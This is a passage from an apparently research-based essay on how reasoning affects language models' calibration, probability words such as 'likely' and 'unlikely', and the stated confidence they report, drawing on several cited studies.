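Three graduate students who work with language models compared MetaFaith's responses with those from the basic hedging instruction, and preferred MetaFaith's in 83% of 120 cases. They judged which responses conveyed confidence more helpfully and reliably, so the result doesn't show whether the students inferred the right probabilities.

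In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a model's answers were to be correct and compared these judgements with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

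When the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that shows its step-by-step reasoning could therefore make readers more confident by writing more, unless its wording conveys how unsure it is.

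## Why can reasoning improve the number and not the word?

In Tang and colleagues' test, calculating first helped GPT-4 choose the word that matched the data on the researchers' scale. But none of the experiments described so far shows that reasoning brings a model's probability words closer to how readers understand them. One explanation is that reasoning helps with calculation, while the meaning of "unlikely" depends on how people use it. Reasoning might also make a model more coherent or more uniform than people. Or the written reasoning may have little influence on the confidence a model states, or may commit the model to a wrong answer. Each explanation combines demonstrated results with some conjecture.

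### A better estimate can leave the reader further off

Suppose the true probability of an event is $p$, the model estimates it at $q$, and the reader infers $r$ from the model's word. Then

$$|r - p| \le |q - p| + |r - q|$$

The first term on the right is the error in the model's estimate, which a better calculation can shrink. The second is the error in translation, which depends on the word the model picks and how readers use that word. Working out a percentage from trial data doesn't reveal either of these.

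The inequality only sets an upper limit, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. In the trial where 50 of 200 patients developed a headache, $p$ is 25%. Suppose a model that answers straight away overestimates the risk at 40% and calls a headache "possible". O'Brien's doctors had a median of 25% for "possible", so a typical doctor would infer the right risk. If the model calculates first, it might get 25% but write "unlikely", which the doctors took to mean 13%.

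| | Model's estimate | Word | Doctor infers | Error in estimate | Error in translation | Doctor's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers straight away | 40% | "possible" | 25% | 15 points | 15 points | 0 points |
| Calculates first | 25% | "unlikely" | 13% | 0 points | 12 points | 12 points |

The upper limit fell from 30 points to 12, but the doctor's actual error rose from 0 to 12. To avoid that increase, the model would have to reason about how doctors use the two words as well as about the trial. Tang and colleagues asked only for the calculation in their prompt.

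The example is invented, but errors could cancel this way in practice. Petridis and colleagues found that models attach higher numbers to most probability words than people do. If models also use those higher numbers when choosing words, readers will infer a lower probability than the model's estimate, which partly offsets any overestimate. Correcting the overestimate would then leave nothing to offset the error in translating numbers into words.

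There is good evidence that reasoning mainly helps with calculation. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of prompts with and without reasoning from 110 papers. With reasoning, average scores rose from 45.5 to 56.9 on mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation, but only from 56.1 to 56.8 on everything else. In the researchers' own tests of 14 models, as much as 95% of the improvement on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response.

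They then separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Models wrote a plan for a mathematics problem as a short program, then either answered immediately or worked through the program step by step. On many of the problems, having a plan explained little of the improvement, and most of it came from working through the steps. Running the program on a computer usually gave even better results.

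Later tests found a similar division. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compared the two kinds of prompt on three models:

| Questions | Qwen 7B, direct answer | Qwen 7B, with reasoning | Average change, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 23.1% | 91.1% | +60.6 points |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 16.8% | 84.3% | +60.5 points |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 74.1% | 78.7% | +3.2 points |
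| Science exams (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% | 90.5% | +1.4 points |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 74.4% | 45.7% | +1.2 points |

Programming doesn't fit neatly. It is as formal as mathematics, yet the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points to a gain of 23.2, depending on the model. The limits may also come partly from training. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that open reasoning models improved little across a range of tasks, while a commercial one from Google improved on many. The paper suggests that the open models had trained mostly on mathematics.

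Written steps help with counting how many of 20 heights are below 99, but no agreed formula determines whether to call 60% "maybe" or "likely". People learn such words mostly from examples, and explicit reasoning may even make choosing between them harder. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, chain-of-thought prompting can make models worse at picking up an unstated grammar or learning rules with exceptions. But nobody has shown that the same is true of choosing probability words.

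Sprague and colleagues' list of exceptions contains some evidence against the idea. One exception is stated confidence, based on Xiong and colleagues' study, but the improvement there was largest on mathematics and dates, where reasoning produced more correct answers. Reasoning also helped on CommitmentBank, which tests how committed a speaker is to the truth of a statement, a task much closer to interpreting a hedge.

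The inequality is proven, and reasoning's advantage on calculation is well demonstrated. But it is still a conjecture that this explains the results for probability words, because no one has measured $p$, $q$ and $r$ for the same questions with and without reasoning. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave models the correct probability, the models' choice of words did not improve, which fits the explanation. It would be evidence against the explanation if models that already had the correct probability chose words closer to people's when they reasoned about the choice.

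### Coherent answers can be less human

People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, or 15 points short of 100. For the models that Petridis and colleagues tested, the sum was only about 4 points short. The standard deviation across models was 5.4 points, so the human figure is about two standard deviations from the model average.

People aren't making a mistake when the probabilities they assign to "likely" and "unlikely" don't add up to 100%. The probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 100%, but the two words don't have to describe opposite events. Someone who uses "likely" for a 70% chance of rain and "unlikely" for a 15% chance is coherent if they use another phrase for the 30% chance of no rain.

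Readers can misunderstand a model that uses "likely" and "unlikely" as mirror images if they don't interpret the words that way. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance of rain, and writes that rain is "likely" and a dry day "unlikely". The reader infers 70% for rain but only 15% for a dry day, when the model's estimate was 30%. The model would still pass Tang and colleagues' test of pair-wise consistency, because its numbers are coherent and its words are opposites. To be understood correctly, it would have to describe a dry day with a phrase that isn't the mirror image of "likely", something like "less likely than not".

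People's numerical judgements, however, often violate probability theory. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had judged Donald Trump's and Joe Biden's chances in several states shortly before the 2020 election. Each person answered 78 questions, some about one state and others about combinations, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time in the role of someone with one participant's age, gender, education and home state.

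| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's and Biden's chances in one state, average distance from 100% | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| The four possible results in two states, average distance from 100% | 125 points | 0.1 points |
| "Both" judged more probable than one of the two events | 58.5% of judgements | 18.8% |
| "Either" judged less probable than one of the two events | 57.5% of judgements | 18.7% |

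GPT-5 was far more coherent, although the experiment made the first test easy for it. The six questions about single states came first, and GPT-5 could always see its seven most recent answers. When asked about Biden in Ohio, it could therefore subtract its figure for Trump in Ohio from 100, if it had already given one. But people also answered these questions close together and still missed by about 25 points on average.

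Any information GPT-5 may have had about who won doesn't explain its lower error rates. It made even fewer errors on combined events when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about the 2028 election without naming candidates.

The comparison shows that a reasoning model can be much more coherent than people on this task, but not that reasoning is the cause, because GPT-5 used its default reasoning setting throughout. Imannezhad and colleagues also cite earlier research in which GPT-4 made fewer such errors than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so some of the improvement probably came before models were trained to reason at length. The answers were also numbers, so they aren't direct evidence of how GPT-5 uses words.

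Reasoning may make a model's probability words less human by making them more coherent, but this is a conjecture. Petridis and colleagues give the sums for "likely" and "unlikely" only for the prompt without an explanation. It would count against the conjecture if reasoning moved the models' sum from about 96 towards people's 85. It would also count against it if GPT-5 were just as coherent with minimal reasoning in a repeat of the election test, because reasoning would then not be the cause.

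### Matching the average and matching the spread

A model can also match people's average number for a word without matching their disagreement about it. Suppose people are equally likely to answer 10, 20 or 30 for "unlikely". A model that always answers 20 would look human on a measure that compares averages, but less so on one that also compares the spread of answers.

Let $M$ be a model's answer and $X$ the answer of a randomly chosen person. If they are independent, with averages $\mu_M$ and $\mu_X$ and variances $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, the average squared difference between them is

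$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(M - X)^2\bigr] = (\mu_M - \mu_X)^2 + \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_X^2$$

In the example, the model that always answers 20 gets an average squared difference of about 67, which is the variance of people's answers. The model that answers 10, 20 and 30 as often as people do gets about 133. It imitates people perfectly, but its score is twice as bad because any variation in a model's answers adds to the difference. Similarly, in the test by Belem and colleagues, several models matched a random person more often than other people did.

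GPT-5's answers in the election test were much more uniform than people's. For one state, the gap between the total of its figures and 100% had a standard deviation of 0.045 points across the 553 roles, compared with 23.8 points across people. Varying the roles' age, gender and level of education had no clear effect on how often the model made errors with combined events. Telling a model to play different people may therefore not be enough to reproduce human variation.

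Petridis and colleagues found less variation when models explained their answers, but they warn that this may not reflect better understanding. They cite research in which chain-of-thought prompting made models fall back on a narrow set of answers.

People's answers differ partly because each person has their own habits with a word, while a model's answers to the same prompt differ because of random sampling. A model that answered 20 every time could still report that many readers would say 10 or 30. The more direct test would be to ask the model how 100 people would answer, with and without reasoning, and compare the two forecasts with a survey.

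The right goal depends on how the model is used. A chatbot advising a patient should use a word that most readers will understand correctly, and random variation in its wording would make that harder. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs its wording to vary as people's does.

A single repeated answer has no spread, so it cannot reproduce human disagreement. Reasoning may cause this uniformity, but that is a conjecture, because Petridis and colleagues asked models for the number before the explanation. The conjecture would be less plausible if repeated answers varied as much with reasoning as without it. Some leading models gave more varied answers for "possible" when they had to explain them, which suggests that the conjecture doesn't hold for every word.

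### Does the written reasoning determine the confidence?

Written reasoning could fail to improve stated confidence for two reasons. The model may have settled on its answer and confidence early, so that the reasoning has little effect on either. Or the model may argue for one answer as it reasons, and become too confident in that answer as a result. Researchers can tell these two cases apart by changing the reasoning and checking whether the confidence changes too.

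Some evidence suggests that models settle on a level of confidence early. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes earlier work in which models' confidence in their final answer often stayed stable while they reasoned. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, while it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They found a signal of that confidence immediately after the answer, before the model had to state a rating.

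To test whether this signal affected the stated confidence, they copied the activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, and the stated confidence fell. Copying in the other direction raised it. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer while it produced the rating had no more effect than a control. The model therefore seems to retrieve a confidence estimate it has already computed. This could explain why asking models to reason about their confidence after answering changed little in the tests by Tian and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues.

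However, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma not to reason in the main experiments. They also found the signal after the answer in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, but there information about confidence was spread through the reasoning text too. When Yoon and colleagues cut the passages in which a reasoning model explored alternatives and backtracked, its calibration got worse, so the written reasoning did affect the stated confidence in at least that model.

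*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning commits a model to an answer. The paper tracks the probability that models assign to their final answer as they reason about images. In one example, a model measured a 2-inch object as 3 inches long. Its probability for "3" climbed as the reasoning approached that conclusion, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning. Once the model has written that the length is 3 inches, "3" is the obvious next word, whether or not it is right.

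Longer reasoning generally went with lower confidence in these tests, so length alone was not the cause. These results measure confidence by the probability of the answer's words. When Welch and colleagues instead asked the model whether its answer was correct, the effect of reasoning was mixed. Agreement among repeated answers remained a reliable signal and often improved.

A similar pattern can appear in the reasoning text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, described itself as "fairly sure" and gave the wrong answer.

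Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, turn this idea into a model they call hypothesis lock-in. An early guess makes supporting text more likely, the supporting text raises confidence, and the guess becomes harder to abandon. They predict that calibration error will fall with a little reasoning and rise with more. But when they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions, the error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then 0.015 as the reasoning budget grew. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every budget. These results can't both be right, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here more than 0.25, so the study provides no real support for hypothesis lock-in.

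A different kind of commitment, whether a model would give its answer to a user, may matter more for stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and their confidence in it, and later had them choose whether to show that answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Four reasoning models answered four sets of questions. In 15 of the 16 model and question-set combinations, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16, compared with 0.13 for four models running without reasoning.

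Part of this difference could be automatic. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, even if it predicts correctness only roughly. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that could be predicted from the probabilities of the answer options. In the models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The check is less convincing for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer captures little of their uncertainty.

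Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that strengthening or weakening Gemma's internal confidence signal changed how often the model declined to answer. In their tests, stated confidence and answer probabilities each captured only part of that signal. A model may therefore have better information about its uncertainty than its words or numbers convey.

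These experiments show that stated confidence can reflect something other than the chance of being right, even in reasoning models. Reasoning may make this worse by committing a model to its answer, but that is a conjecture. It would lose support if stated confidence in wrong answers usually fell as models reasoned for longer without changing their answer. Another idea is that the reasoning is irrelevant to stated confidence. This would be false if edits to the reasoning text reliably changed the confidence, and Yoon and colleagues' results are already evidence against it for one model.

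Neither idea explains why a number would improve and a word would not. Kumaran asked the models without reasoning to rate their confidence on a scale of ten labels and as a number from 0 to 100. Both ratings predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness.
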